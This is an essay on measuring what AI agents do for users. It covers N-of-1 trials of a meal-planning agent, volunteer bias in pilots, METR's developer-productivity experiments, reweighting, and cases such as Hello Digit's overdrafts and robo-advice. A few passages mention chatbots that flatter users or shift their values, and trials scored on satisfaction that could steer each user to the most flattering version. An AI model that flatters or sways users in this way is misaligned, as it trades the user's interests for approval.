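The spread of time savings across users can matter more to a developer than the mean. If true savings follow a bell curve with a mean of 2 hours and a standard deviation of 1 hour, about 2% of users lose time by using the meal planner. If the standard deviation is 3 hours instead, about 25% do. A large trial that gives half its participants the planner and compares the two groups' averages would show a saving of 2 hours in both cases.

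Pooled results don't cover people who never took part, and they can mislead about those who dropped out. Schmid and Yang analyse N-of-1 trials of two special diets in 54 children with inflammatory bowel disease. Only 21 children completed all four diet periods, and 24 withdrew before finishing both diets. The diets almost certainly reduced pain in the children who completed all four periods but did not help those who withdrew, so pooling only the completers' results would have made the diets look better than they were. The two diets did about equally well, and randomising their order made that comparison fair. The trials could not fairly compare either diet with the children's usual food, which they ate only in the first two weeks.

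A pooled series of N-of-1 trials estimates the mean and spread of individual effects for the kind of people who enrolled. Correcting for selective enrolment requires separate information about people who did not enrol.

### A trial of an AI meal planner

Someone who wants to know whether an agent's meal planning helps could copy SAMSON with an eighteen-week trial, divided into six three-week blocks. In one week of each block, the agent chooses the dinners and orders the groceries. In another, the same app orders groceries for dinners picked at random from dishes the household has cooked before. In the remaining week, the household plans and shops for itself. Software randomizes the order of the weeks within each block. It doesn't reveal whether the app or the household will plan the coming week until Sunday evening, so that nobody puts off a big shop until the app comes back. Everyone who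 eats the dinners rates them, including people who never asked for an agent, and the household logs its time and spending.

The random menus serve as the placebo. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that planning and shopping take 180 minutes in weeks when the household does them itself, 110 in the random-menu weeks and 100 in the agent's weeks. The agent saves 80 minutes, but 70 of them come from having an app order the food, whatever the plan, which a much simpler program could do.

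Six blocks is about the minimum. If the agent's menus were no better than random ones, they would still win all six comparisons one time in 64. With four blocks, they would win all four one time in 16.

Schmid and Yang's criteria for an N-of-1 trial include a stable, chronic condition, a treatment that acts quickly, no carryover, and an outcome that is easy to measure and returns to its starting level after each period. Meal planning meets most of them, because people eat dinner every day and a bad menu is over by the next morning. Nutrition researchers already test diets this way and pool the results in a hierarchical model, as in *Individual Postprandial Glycemic Responses to Diet in n-of-1 Trials*. The obvious carryover is food left over from the agent's last order, which the household can handle by excluding the first two days of each week from the results.

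Stability is harder to achieve because the agent itself may change during the trial, and random order only controls for ordinary variation between weeks. A statin tablet has the same contents in month twelve as in month one, but OpenAI changed the models behind Dots within about two months of launch. An agent also gathers information about its user, so the trial tests a better-informed agent in the eighteenth week than in the first. The company could freeze the software for the length of the trial, but the result would then apply to a version that users may no longer be able to get.

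People can't be fully blinded to whether an AI is managing their lives, because they notice whether they have planned their own dinners. That could matter a lot, since expectation produced most of the symptoms in SAMSON. *Bloom (2025)*, a trial of an app for changing behaviour, gave its control group the same app without the AI features, so it had no chat and its notifications came from templates. This comparison removes the effect of having a new app, but not the effect of knowing that it contains AI. Researchers can blind users more thoroughly when they compare two versions of an agent. Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, suggest alternating between a version that remembers earlier conversations and one that doesn't, or between a formal and a casual style, and analysing each user separately. This shows which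 version suits a user, but not whether they would be better off with neither.

Reminders to pay bills, take medicine or go for a walk are another good candidate, with ordinary phone alarms as the comparison. But a reminder may create a habit. Suppose an agent gets someone to take three extra walks a week, and half of the effect lasts into the following week. If every week without the agent follows a week with it, the trial will show a gain of 1.5 walks instead of 3. Researchers try to eliminate this effect in drug trials, but here a lasting habit may be what the user wanted. Longer periods without the agent would show how long the habit lasts.

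### Job changes, lost skills and deferring to the agent

An N-of-1 trial cannot test a decision such as taking a job, because a person cannot take the job and leave it in alternating weeks. The decision changes the person's situation for good, and its results may take years to appear. *Combined N-of-1 trials to investigate mexiletine in non-dystrophic myotonia*, the plan for a trial in a muscle disease, notes the same limit in medicine and calls the method hardly applicable to surgery or to acute and quickly progressing illness. An agent's advice to move house, end a relationship or accept a settlement raises the same problem as surgery. Alternating weeks with and without the agent could test whether it finds more job advertisements, but not whether its user should have resigned.

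Less obviously, lost skills can make an agent look better than it is. In an invented example, a man handles 10 errands a week by himself and 12 with an agent. After six months of relying on the agent, he has forgotten passwords, deadlines and how to deal with the insurance company, and he manages only 7 errands without the agent's help. A trial that starts at that point and alternates weeks with and without the agent will show a benefit of 5 errands a week. Yet he handles only 2 more than he did before he had the agent, and if the service shuts down he will handle 3 fewer. The weeks without the agent show how he manages without it now, not how he would have managed if he had never used it.

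To detect this, researchers have to measure the skill before people first use the agent, or compare different people. In *Designing Against Deskilling (2026)*, participants practised fraction arithmetic with or without an AI assistant, and then all took a test without it. This design works even if the effect never wears off, because no one has to return to an earlier state. Daza describes another option, the multiple baseline design, in which people start the treatment at staggered times and need not stop. Those still waiting show what would have happened without it. But both designs need other people for comparison, so they lose part of the appeal of an N-of-1 trial.

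A habit of deferring to the agent is an even harder problem, because it may affect the measurements as well as the behaviour. Someone used to asking the agent what to do may spend a week without it putting off decisions or asking a different chatbot, and may judge that week by standards picked up from the agent. In *Deflecting the Value Compass (2026)*, 200 adults gave advice on a dilemma and filled in a questionnaire about their values in each of three phases. In the second phase, most of them first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the rest read a fixed AI-written response. The conversations shifted people's priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily. A short washout may be enough after one conversation but may not be after months of daily use. A user whose values have shifted might also sincerely give the agent a higher score than they would have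 at the start.

### What a single user needs to know

Supporters of N-of-1 trials can accept these limits and still say that the method answers the user's own question. A woman deciding whether to keep a meal planner needs to know what it does for her while other people use such agents about as much as they do now, and her own trial estimates that effect. She doesn't need the average effect on a million users, whose households may differ from hers. *N-of-1 randomized trials for psychological and health behavior outcomes* cites the view of the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, a group of medical researchers, that N-of-1 trials "provide the strongest evidence for the decisions of patients".

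Konigorski and colleagues apply the argument to AI. They argue that a model trained on data from millions of people can predict what tends to work, but cannot identify which kind of person a new user is without evidence from that user. They cite models that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment. The models did well on patients from the trial that supplied their data, but no better than chance on patients in other trials of the same treatments. They propose that an AI use population data to suggest a treatment or habit and then, if its prediction is uncertain or the stakes are high, run an N-of-1 trial to test whether the suggestion works for that user.

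This case is strong for decisions like meal planning, but the claim that people who run such trials end up better off is weaker. Samuel and colleagues looked for experiments comparing patients who went through an N-of-1 trial with patients who received ordinary care. They found 12, eight of which had published results. Only one showed a benefit on its main outcome, and its researchers had not properly randomised the patients. Most of the experiments were too small to detect a modest benefit, so it is still unclear whether N-of-1 trials leave patients better off.

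Effort may be part of the reason. In Herrett and colleagues' series, 86 of the 200 people did not finish, although they had a medical reason to want the answer. Rating dinners for eighteen weeks is a lot of work for someone deciding whether to keep a $20 subscription. An agent could do most of that work by randomising the order of the weeks, logging the time and analysing the results. But its developer would then probably choose what to measure, and the outcomes that Konigorski and colleagues suggest are satisfaction, task success and engagement. The Stanford experiments on personal conflicts showed that people can prefer a chatbot that makes them less empathetic, so a trial that scored satisfaction could lead each user to the version that flatters them most.

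## Volunteers in a wellness programme, an AI browser and a coding study

Researchers usually know very little about the people who turn a trial down. But when the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign tested a wellness programme on its staff in 2016, it had payroll records and gym entry logs for everyone it invited, and insurance claims for about two-thirds of them. In *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, Jones, Molitor and Reif used these records to work out what the programme would have seemed to achieve if nobody had run a randomised trial, and compared that with their trial's results.

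### Two rounds of volunteering

In July 2016 the researchers invited 12,459 employees to fill in a 15-minute online survey, in return for a $30 gift card and a chance to join a second part of the study. Of these, 4,834 (39%) completed it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,300 to a group that could join the wellness programme and 1,534 to a control group that could not. The programme began with a health screening and an online questionnaire about habits, followed by classes in subjects such as tai chi, weight management and personal finance. Employees could take part during paid working hours and earn up to $350 in the first year. Even so, only 56% of the group that could join completed the screening and questionnaire, and 27% completed an activity that autumn.

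People volunteered twice, and similar people came forward each time. In the year before the programme, medical care cost an average of $579 a month for employees who did not enrol, against $465 and $506 in the two groups that did. Those who enrolled were also more likely to have run in the town's annual races. Among those who could then join the programme, medical care had cost $115 a month less for people who completed the screening and questionnaire than for those who did not, and the people who completed them were again more likely to be runners.

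Compared with staff who did not volunteer, a smaller share of volunteers had very high medical costs, but a smaller share also had none at all. The programme seems to have appealed most to people who saw a doctor now and then, not simply to the healthiest. Volunteers also took slightly more sick leave, and fewer of them worked more than 50 hours a week.

### Participants against everyone else

Most earlier studies of wellness programmes compared participants with non-participants. Jones and colleagues made the same comparison among the 3,300 people in their study who had the chance to join. For the randomised result, they compared all 3,300 with the control group, whether or not they had taken part. Medical spending was $10.80 a month higher in the group offered the programme. If the programme affected only participants, they account for the whole difference, so the researchers in effect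 divided it by the share who took part (roughly 0.6 among people with insurance records), which gives about $18 a month per participant.

| First-year outcome | Participants minus non-participants | Same, adjusted | Randomised effect of taking part | Same, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending per month | −$137 | −$104 | +$18 | +$52 |
| Days at the campus gym per year | +3.5 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
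| Ran in the 2017 races (percentage points) | +5.9 | +2.4 | +0.3 | −1.1 |
| Left the university (percentage points) | −8.0 | −6.3 | −2.2 | −2.3 |

None of the randomised effects in the table differs significantly from zero. Of the 42 outcomes the researchers examined after a year, only two changed significantly: more people said they had ever had a health screening, and more believed that management cared about health and safety. Yet a company selling this programme could have truthfully reported that participants cost about $1,650 a year less than their colleagues, went to the gym more and were less likely to leave.

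The two methods disagree because participants would have differed from non-participants anyway:

Participants' mean − non-participants' mean = average effect on participants + (participants' mean without the programme − non-participants' mean without it)

For medical spending, this is −$137 = $18 + (−$155). Most of the $155 existed before the programme began, when the same two groups differed by $115.

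Comparing participants with similar non-participants did not close the gap between the observational and randomised estimates of spending. Jones and colleagues had unusually good data for this comparison, including earlier spending, age, sex, salary, and survey answers on smoking, exercise and chronic illness. The adjusted columns control for the variables that software selected as useful. Adjustment shrank the apparent saving from $137 to $104, but the randomised estimate moved too, and the gap stayed at about $155. Adjustment worked better for gym visits, where it removed more than half of the discrepancy. The randomised spending estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of $59 to $79, but the adjusted saving of $104 still falls outside the 99% confidence interval around the adjusted randomised estimate. Participants must have differed from similar-looking colleagues in ways the data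 did not capture.

Comparing participants with non-participants can also miss an effect. Employees offered the programme were 5.7 percentage points more likely than the control group to believe that management made health a priority. Participants and non-participants hardly differed on this question, presumably because both had received the offer.

Jones and colleagues collected 112 earlier estimates of how wellness programmes affect medical spending and absence from work. The 95% confidence intervals from their own study rule out 94 of them, or 84%. Volunteering is unlikely to explain all of these differences, because the intervals also rule out 21 of the 22 estimates from randomised trials. Publication bias is probably part of the explanation. Among earlier studies that reported standard errors, those without a statistically significant result seem to have been only about a third as likely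 to be published as those with significant savings. Programmes and workplaces also differ, and Jones and colleagues studied only one university.

*Effects of a Workplace Wellness Program on Employee Health*, by Reif, Chan and colleagues, followed the same employees for two years. It found no significant effect on blood pressure, cholesterol, weight or any other clinical measurement. Employees with access to the programme became slightly more optimistic about their health, and estimated lower odds that they had problems such as high cholesterol. Only 1,761 of the 4,834 volunteers came to the final screening, which was also voluntary, so the two-year clinical measurements describe about 14% of the employees whom the university first invited.

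Random assignment allowed a fair comparison among people who had enrolled, but it could not show how the programme would have affected the 7,625 who hadn't. It might have done nothing for them either. But Jones and colleagues point out that unhealthy employees may have the most to gain, and they were the least likely to enrol.

### The first people to use an AI agent

The best record of who adopts AI agents first comes from Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. In July 2025 it released Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that can send emails, fill in forms and make purchases. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025), whose authors mostly work at Perplexity, analyses the behaviour of millions of Comet users up to 22 October that year.

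Perplexity released Comet in stages, much as OpenAI later did with Dots. Subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and some people from a waiting list got it on 9 July. Subscribers to a $20 plan got it from 13 August, and everyone else on 2 October.

| Date of access | Share of users | Share of people who tried the agent | Share of requests to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 4.3% | 7.7% | 18.9% |
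| 13 August | 28.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% |
| 2 October | 67.4% | 54.2% | 32.7% |

People in the July group were about twice as likely to try the agent as people in the October group, and they made nine times as many requests each. Much of the ninefold difference may come from having had more time, because the July group had access for 15 weeks of the study and the October group for less than three. If everyone had started on the first possible day, people in the July group would have made a little under twice as many requests each per week. Some of them surely started later, so the real ratio is probably higher.

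Both figures also combine the effects of enthusiasm and money. Someone who pays $200 a month for an AI service before it includes an agent is unusual in several ways that the access dates can't separate.

Use was heaviest in rich and well-educated countries. Across the 100 countries with the most agent users, the number of agent users per million people had a correlation of 0.85 with income per person (both on a logarithmic scale) and 0.75 with average years of schooling. These country-level correlations don't show that richer or better-educated people within a country use the agent more, and Yang and colleagues had no data on individual users' income or schooling.

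They did estimate people's occupations, using software that guessed from what each person had typed. Digital technology accounted for 28% of agent users and 30% of requests. Together with academia, finance, marketing and entrepreneurship, it made up more than 70% of both. But technology workers were already 26% of all Comet users, so they were only slightly more likely than other Comet users to try the agent. Most of the self-selection had happened earlier, when people decided whether to install a new browser, and a company that compared agent users only with its other customers would miss it. In a survey of some early users, the typical respondent was a man of 35 or older who worked full-time in technology.

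Early users of AI are not always young or middle-aged men who work with computers. In *Shopping with a Platform AI Assistant*, Yan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied 31 million users of Ctrip, China's largest online travel platform, which had added an AI assistant to its app. About 6% had tried it by July 2025. The rate was higher among people aged 50 or over (10.7%) than among those under 24 (4.6%), and slightly higher among women (7.1%) than men (6.0%).

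The difference probably comes from what people had to do to start using each product. Comet's users had to install new software, and most of the early ones had to pay for it. Ctrip's users tapped an icon in an app they already had, and the assistant may have helped most with requests that are hard to turn into search keywords. People can use Muse inside WhatsApp or in its own app, so its early users could resemble either group.

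Age and sex did not predict well who would use the Ctrip assistant. Given one user and one non-user, a model using only demographics identified the user 63.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When Yan and colleagues added data on how heavily each person used the app, the figure rose to 96%. Users of the assistant had spent more than twice as long logged in as non-users. The researchers warn that heavy app users also see the assistant's icon more often, so this may reflect exposure as much as willingness.

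The people most likely to try a tool can be less likely to keep using it. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, followed software engineers at Microsoft after the company gave them access to a new coding agent. Engineers who had often used an older AI assistant had up to 83% higher odds of trying the new agent than those who had never used the assistant, but 12% to 15% lower odds of continuing to use it. The best predictor of trying the agent was whether colleagues already had. If more than a quarter of the engineers under the same senior manager were using it, an engineer's odds of trying it roughly tripled.

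### Developers who would not work without AI

The volunteers in the Illinois wellness programme made it look better than it was. Enthusiasts were missing from a study of AI coding tools, which probably made the tools look worse.

In early 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran an experiment with 16 experienced open-source developers. Their tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR began a larger experiment that August, but in February 2026 Becker, Rush and colleagues reported in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the new data were unreliable.

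The design was sensible. Each developer listed the tasks they meant to do, and for each one a random draw decided whether they could use AI. They then recorded how long it took. The study covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR (2026) gives these estimates:

| Group | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 developers from the first study | −18% | −38% to +9% |
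| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means tasks took less time with AI. Both intervals include zero, so on their face the results are compatible with no effect.

By then, however, many developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, and more of them declined to take part. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One reported avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably mattered too.

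In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take the same time by hand. AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four. If she submits only the first six, a randomised experiment would correctly measure a 5% saving on those tasks, but the saving across all ten would be 23%.

Two other problems arose once tasks were in the study. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

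METR concluded that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speedup. This conclusion assumes that developers could tell which tasks AI would speed up. METR's first experiment casts doubt on that, because developers overestimated the effect of AI on their time by about 40 percentage points. If their expectations were no better than guesses, withholding the tasks they expected AI to speed up most would hardly have biased the estimates.

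The developers' expectations do seem somewhat informative. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found an overall speedup of 6%. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a large difference, so the contrast may be exaggerated. Still, the difference is in the direction METR assumed, and "probably a lower bound" seems a fair reading of weak evidence.

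The studies' different demands on participants explain much of the contrast with Illinois, where employees spent only 15 minutes enrolling. METR asked people to do half their tasks without a tool that many of them had come to rely on. Any trial of a life-managing AI that includes weeks without the agent will have the same trouble recruiting, and it will get worse as people get used to their agents. A household that depends on its meal planner, for example, is unlikely to sign up for six weeks without it. If a pilot simply gives people the agent, the sceptics are the ones who will stay away.

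Surveys don't require taking anything away from participants, but people also volunteer for them. In early 2026 METR asked technical workers how much AI had changed their work and received 349 usable responses. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were only 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. Respondents who used AI more reported bigger gains, so if heavy users were also more likely to reply, the medians are too high for technical workers in general. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR (2026) suspects that they answered more cautiously because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed.

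Later studies rely less on individual volunteers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but software output rose less, partly because colleagues took longer to review the extra code. This design doesn't depend on which employees were keen, although companies still chose when to adopt the tools. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft engineers who took up coding agents completed about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have. That estimate covers only engineers who chose to use the agents, not colleagues who never opened them.

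### Reweighting a pilot

If researchers know how their volunteers differ from the population, they can correct for it by counting some participants more than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people fall into two groups. Keen users gain 10 hours of free time a month from an agent, and everyone else loses 2 hours, mostly to checking and correcting what it does. A pilot has 200 participants, of whom 80% are keen. Its average is

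0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = +7.6 hours.

In the population only 10% of people are keen, so the average there is

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8 hours.

The difference of 8.4 hours is pure volunteer bias.

Researchers reweight the pilot by giving each participant a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pilot. Each keen participant gets a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125, and each of the others gets 0.9 ÷ 0.2 = 4.5. The 160 keen participants then count as 20 people and the other 40 as 180, and the weighted average is −0.8.

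Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the result now depends mostly on 40 people. If measured gains within each group have a standard deviation of 8 hours, the standard error rises from about 0.6 hours for the plain average to about 1.1 after reweighting, as if the pilot had 49 participants instead of 200. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −3.0 to +1.4 hours, so the researchers could say that the gain is far below 7.6 hours but not that the agent does harm. A pilot with 20 keen participants and 180 others would have been much more useful, but it is harder to recruit for.

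The answer also depends on the share of people who are keen, which is 10% in this example. The average turns positive once that share exceeds one in six. A company that estimated the share from a survey with a 2% response rate might easily get 20%, and would then calculate an average gain of 0.4 hours. The share can also change. At Microsoft, engineers became much more likely to try the agent once their colleagues were using it, so a person who isn't keen during a pilot may be keen two years later. That person still might not gain 10 hours, because being persuaded by colleagues doesn't make someone good at using an agent.

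### When reweighting fails

Reweighting assumes that, within each group, people who joined the pilot gain as much as people who didn't. But the 40 participants who weren't keen were unusual in joining at all. Perhaps they had time to spare, and busier people who weren't keen would have lost 5 hours instead of 2. Since nearly everyone who wasn't keen stayed out of the pilot, the true average would then be close to −3.5 hours. Or perhaps those who stayed out had so much paperwork that they would have gained 3 hours each, which would make the true average about +3.7. The pilot data and the reweighted estimate of −0.8 would be the same in both cases.

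Standard background questions don't capture willingness to take part well. At Ctrip, matching users of the assistant to non-users by age and sex would have left most of the difference between them. At Illinois, even controlling for a long list of health and work variables didn't shrink the spending discrepancy. That discrepancy concerns what people would have spent anyway, and a pilot with its own control group avoids that error. The discrepancy doesn't prove that volunteers and non-volunteers gain different amounts. But if people with similar measured backgrounds can differ by $155 a month in medical spending, it would be rash to assume that they gain equally from an agent.

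Sometimes a group is missing from a pilot altogether, and weighting cannot make up for its absence. The 69 employees who chose to join Project Deal, an office market in which AI agents traded on their behalf, cannot represent pensioners however researchers weight them. Nor can weighting make up for the tasks that METR's developers never submitted. TFD tried to allow for those by assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable ones in the data. Under that assumption, the speedup rose from 6% to about 20%. TFD states that this cannot truly correct the result, because the 20% comes from an assumption about people and tasks that nobody observed.

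People missing from the early data may also want different things from AI. For *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sampled up to 250 users of a free Microsoft chatbot from each of 227 countries in 2024, so that large, rich countries could not dominate the data. People in poorer countries used the chatbot more for schoolwork, and people in richer ones used it more for leisure. Household tasks and personal care, the uses closest to what Muse and Dots do, were the main use for fewer than 10% of people and were more common in richer countries. In many Asian and African countries, people wrote to the chatbot in English more than the local mix of languages would suggest, especially where AI models handled the local languages poorly. The sample still excluded people who never used the chatbot or had fewer than five conversations with it. A pilot in English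 could therefore miss the people who would struggle most with an agent and the tasks they would give it.

When a group is missing from a study, researchers can still estimate how much it could change the result. Suppose the −0.8 hours describes 85% of the population, and the other 15% have no smartphone and were never in the pilot. If an agent could plausibly change the missing group's free time by anything from −10 to +10 hours a month, the average for the whole population lies between about −2.2 and +0.8 hours. That range is wide, but it rests on a stated assumption, which readers can change if they find it too generous or too strict.

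Recruiting some of the reluctant people in the first place is better, so METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person works either entirely with AI or entirely without it. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but METR expects it to drive away even more of the developers who refuse to work without AI.

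Varying the payment can also show whether reluctant people gain less. The Illinois researchers chose the size of each person's reward at random, and a company testing an agent could do something similar. In another invented example, it picks people at random from the population and offers some $20 to join a controlled trial and others $200. Of those offered $20, 10% join, and they gain an average of 8 hours a month. Of those offered $200, 40% join, and they gain an average of 3.5 hours. If everyone who would join for $20 would also join for $200, and the money itself doesn't change how people use the agent, then the extra 30% who join only for the larger sum gain an average of (0.4 × 3.5 − 0.1 × 8) ÷ 0.3 = 2 hours. Gains fall as people become harder to recruit, which gives the company some reason to expect less than 2 hours for the 60% who refuse even $200. But it won't have any measurements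 from them unless somebody enrols them by default.

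## Automatic saving and automated investment advice

US employers have long enrolled new staff in retirement savings plans by default, and economists have studied the results for more than 20 years. Companies also sell apps that decide how much a customer saves and software that chooses investments. These tools are simpler than Muse and Dots, but they also make everyday money decisions for people. They have been around long enough for researchers to compare early hopes with later results.

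### Hello Digit and its overdraft guarantee

The San Francisco company Hello Digit opened its savings app to the public in February 2015. Customers gave it access to their checking accounts. Marous (2015) reports in *Is Digit The PFM App To Finally Get America to Save?* that every few days the software compared the balance with the customer's usual pattern, upcoming bills and wages, recent spending and the amount already saved that month. It then moved a small sum, usually $5 to $50, into a separate savings account. Customers could get money back the next business day by sending a text message. "If we're doing things right, you'll forget about us," wrote the founder, Bloch, in *We've Raised Money to Rethink Automated Savings*.

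Bloch reported that Digit users had saved more than $600,000 during an invitation-only test, and Marous found overwhelmingly positive reviews online. Customers eventually saved more than $2.5 billion, according to Bank Innovation's *Digit's Bloch on the future of personal finance*. These totals count the money Digit moved, but they don't show how much of it people would have saved anyway or how much they soon withdrew.

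Digit also told customers that it "never transfers more than you can afford". It guaranteed that its transfers would not cause overdrafts, which occur when a payment exceeds the money in an account and the bank covers it, usually for a fee. If a transfer ever did cause an overdraft, Digit said it would refund the fee.

In August 2022 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) found that the transfers routinely caused overdrafts. Digit received complaints about them every day. Customers had made nearly 70,000 refund requests since 2017, and the company often refused them. It also kept a significant part of the interest on customers' savings after saying it wouldn't. The CFPB fined Digit $2.7 million and ordered it to pay at least $68,145 to customers whose requests it had refused, according to the bureau's *Hello Digit, LLC* (2022). Digit neither admitted nor denied the allegations,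 as Goodman and Tilley (2022) note in *CFPB Announces $2.7 Million Fine Against Consumer Budget-Management Fintech Company*.

The compensation was small compared with the number of requests. If the average fee was $35, $68,145 would cover about 1,950 fees, or less than 3% of the requests. Digit may have refunded most of the overdrafts it caused, or many of the requests may have been unjustified. But the sum was a minimum, covered only people who had asked for a refund, and could not undo other harm, such as a missed rent payment.

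According to Goodman and Tilley, the CFPB alleged that Digit knew its software sometimes relied on stale or inaccurate information, and that 1–2% of users had overdrafts because of the service. Those users are unlikely to have been a random 1–2%. Suppose a customer has a balance B, Digit moves an amount T, and unexpected payments of U arrive before the next wages. Without the transfer, the account is overdrawn if U is more than B. With it, the account is overdrawn if U is more than B − T. So the transfer causes an overdraft only if

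B − T < U ≤ B

If Digit moves $30 from an account holding $3,000, the transfer causes an overdraft only if unexpected payments come to between $2,970 and $3,000, which hardly ever happens. If the account holds $200, a car repair costing between $170 and $200 is enough to cause one. Irregular pay adds to the risk, because late wages have much the same effect as an unexpected bill.

General data on overdrafts fit this reasoning. Nearly 70% of people who overdraw often belonged to groups whose median end-of-day balance was between $237 and $439, according to a CFPB analysis summarised by 24/7 Wall St. (2017). In a 2023 CFPB survey, 34% of households with incomes below $65,000 had paid an overdraft or bounced-payment fee in the previous year, compared with 10% of those above $175,000.

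A test among comfortable users could easily miss the problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the transfers overdraw 10% of customers with low balances and 0.1% of everyone else. If 15% of all customers have low balances, the overall rate is about 1.6%, within the range the CFPB gave. A test on 300 typical customers would almost certainly find at least one overdraft. But if only 2% of the testers have low balances, the expected rate falls to 0.3%, and the test has a 41% chance of finding none.

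Digit already knew this without a better test, though. The CFPB found that the company had known from its inception that its software could not precisely predict a safe amount to transfer and that its transfers routinely caused overdrafts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Enters Into Consent Order With Fintech Company* (2022). Customers had seen the reviews and the guarantee but did not know about these problems.

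AI shopping agents can do similar damage with a single purchase. The average purchase through Muse is over $200, enough to take at least 45% of the balance of an account holding between $237 and $439. Meta's purchase figures, like Digit's totals, don't show how many people ran short of money afterward.

### Who adopts automated investment advice, and who gains

Robo-advice is software that recommends or manages an investment portfolio. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studied a tool that an Indian stockbroker offered its clients from July 2015. The tool loaded a client's stocks and could add up to 15 other heavily traded stocks. It then used three years of daily prices to calculate how to divide the money among them for the highest Sharpe ratio. This ratio is the expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by volatility (how much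 the portfolio's value swings). The client could then place all the recommended trades with one click.

The clients who used it had much the same demographics as those who didn't, but they were far more active:

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Men | 71% | 71% |
| Average logins during the study | 658 | 433 |
| Average number of trades | 186 | 122 |
| Three-month return on stocks bought, relative to the market | −2.55% | −3.60% |

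As with Ctrip's travel assistant, reweighting by age and sex would not make the users typical. They would still be keen traders with above-average results.

Users held an average of only 0.16 more stocks after trying the tool, and the typical user already held 12. But the effect depended on how many stocks people had owned before. Those with one or two roughly doubled the number, their portfolios became much less volatile, and their returns improved relative to the market. Those with more than ten ended up with slightly fewer. Their average returns hardly changed, but they traded more and paid the broker more in fees.

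Some of this might have happened without the tool. Someone with a single stock has little room to diversify less, so a group of such people will probably own more stocks a month later even without advice. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore also looked at days when the broker's human advisers phoned clients to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients called the same day who didn't pick up. This comparison confirmed the overall pattern. It isn't as good as random assignment, because the users had both answered and agreed to try the tool, while the people who missed the call included some who would have refused.

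*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) is a much larger study. It followed more than 55,000 customers of the US fund manager Vanguard, where one of the two researchers worked until 2020. These customers had managed their own investments before signing up for Vanguard's advice service between 2015 and 2017. The service combines software with human advisers and trades automatically once a client accepts a plan. The share of clients' portfolios in index funds, which track a whole market, rose from 46% to 81%. Their Sharpe ratios, which measure return relative to risk, rose by about 16% because risk fell by much more than expected returns did.

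The benefit to clients is less clear on cost. The average annual charge on their funds fell from 0.23% to 0.10%, but advice cost a further 0.30% on portfolios below $5 million. For a client with the median portfolio of about $408,000 and average fund charges, the total bill would rise by roughly $690 a year. In return, the client would get lower risk and save about six hours a year, time that Rossi and Utkus value at $450.

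The customers who gained most had held few stocks, few foreign investments or few index funds. They were also more likely to join the service and less likely to leave. If Vanguard's customers chose partly according to how much they would benefit, the clients' results overstate what customers who did not join would have gained. Rossi and Utkus call their findings descriptive rather than causal because clients chose to sign up. In the Illinois wellness programme, selection may have worked the other way, with people who had less to gain being more likely to join.

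Clients' portfolios also became more alike. Before they joined, the share of their money in stocks ranged from 25% at the 10th percentile to 100% at the 90th. Afterwards it ranged from 40% to 85%. Moving toward the middle may be good for someone who had kept everything in cash or everything in stocks, but no client could have seen the convergence in their own account.

These people are also prosperous. An earlier draft of *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?* (Rossi and Utkus, 2020) reports that their average age at sign-up was 63. *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management* (Reher and Sokolinski, 2024) examines what happened when a large US robo-adviser cut its minimum account balance. Middle-class investors joined, and the paper estimates that they gained moderately, with middle-aged investors gaining three times as much as millennials. The poor did not join, so the change gave no direct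 evidence about them.

### Enrolling people by default

A 401(k) is a retirement account that a US employer sets up and workers pay into from their salaries. Employers often add a matching contribution. Under an opt-in system, new employees have to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs everyone up at a default contribution rate, and people who don't want to save have to opt out.

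In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) compared employees who joined a company before and after it introduced automatic enrolment in its retirement plan. Participation among new employees more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. The change required no tax break or retirement education, and it made automatic enrolment look like a very cheap way to get people to save.

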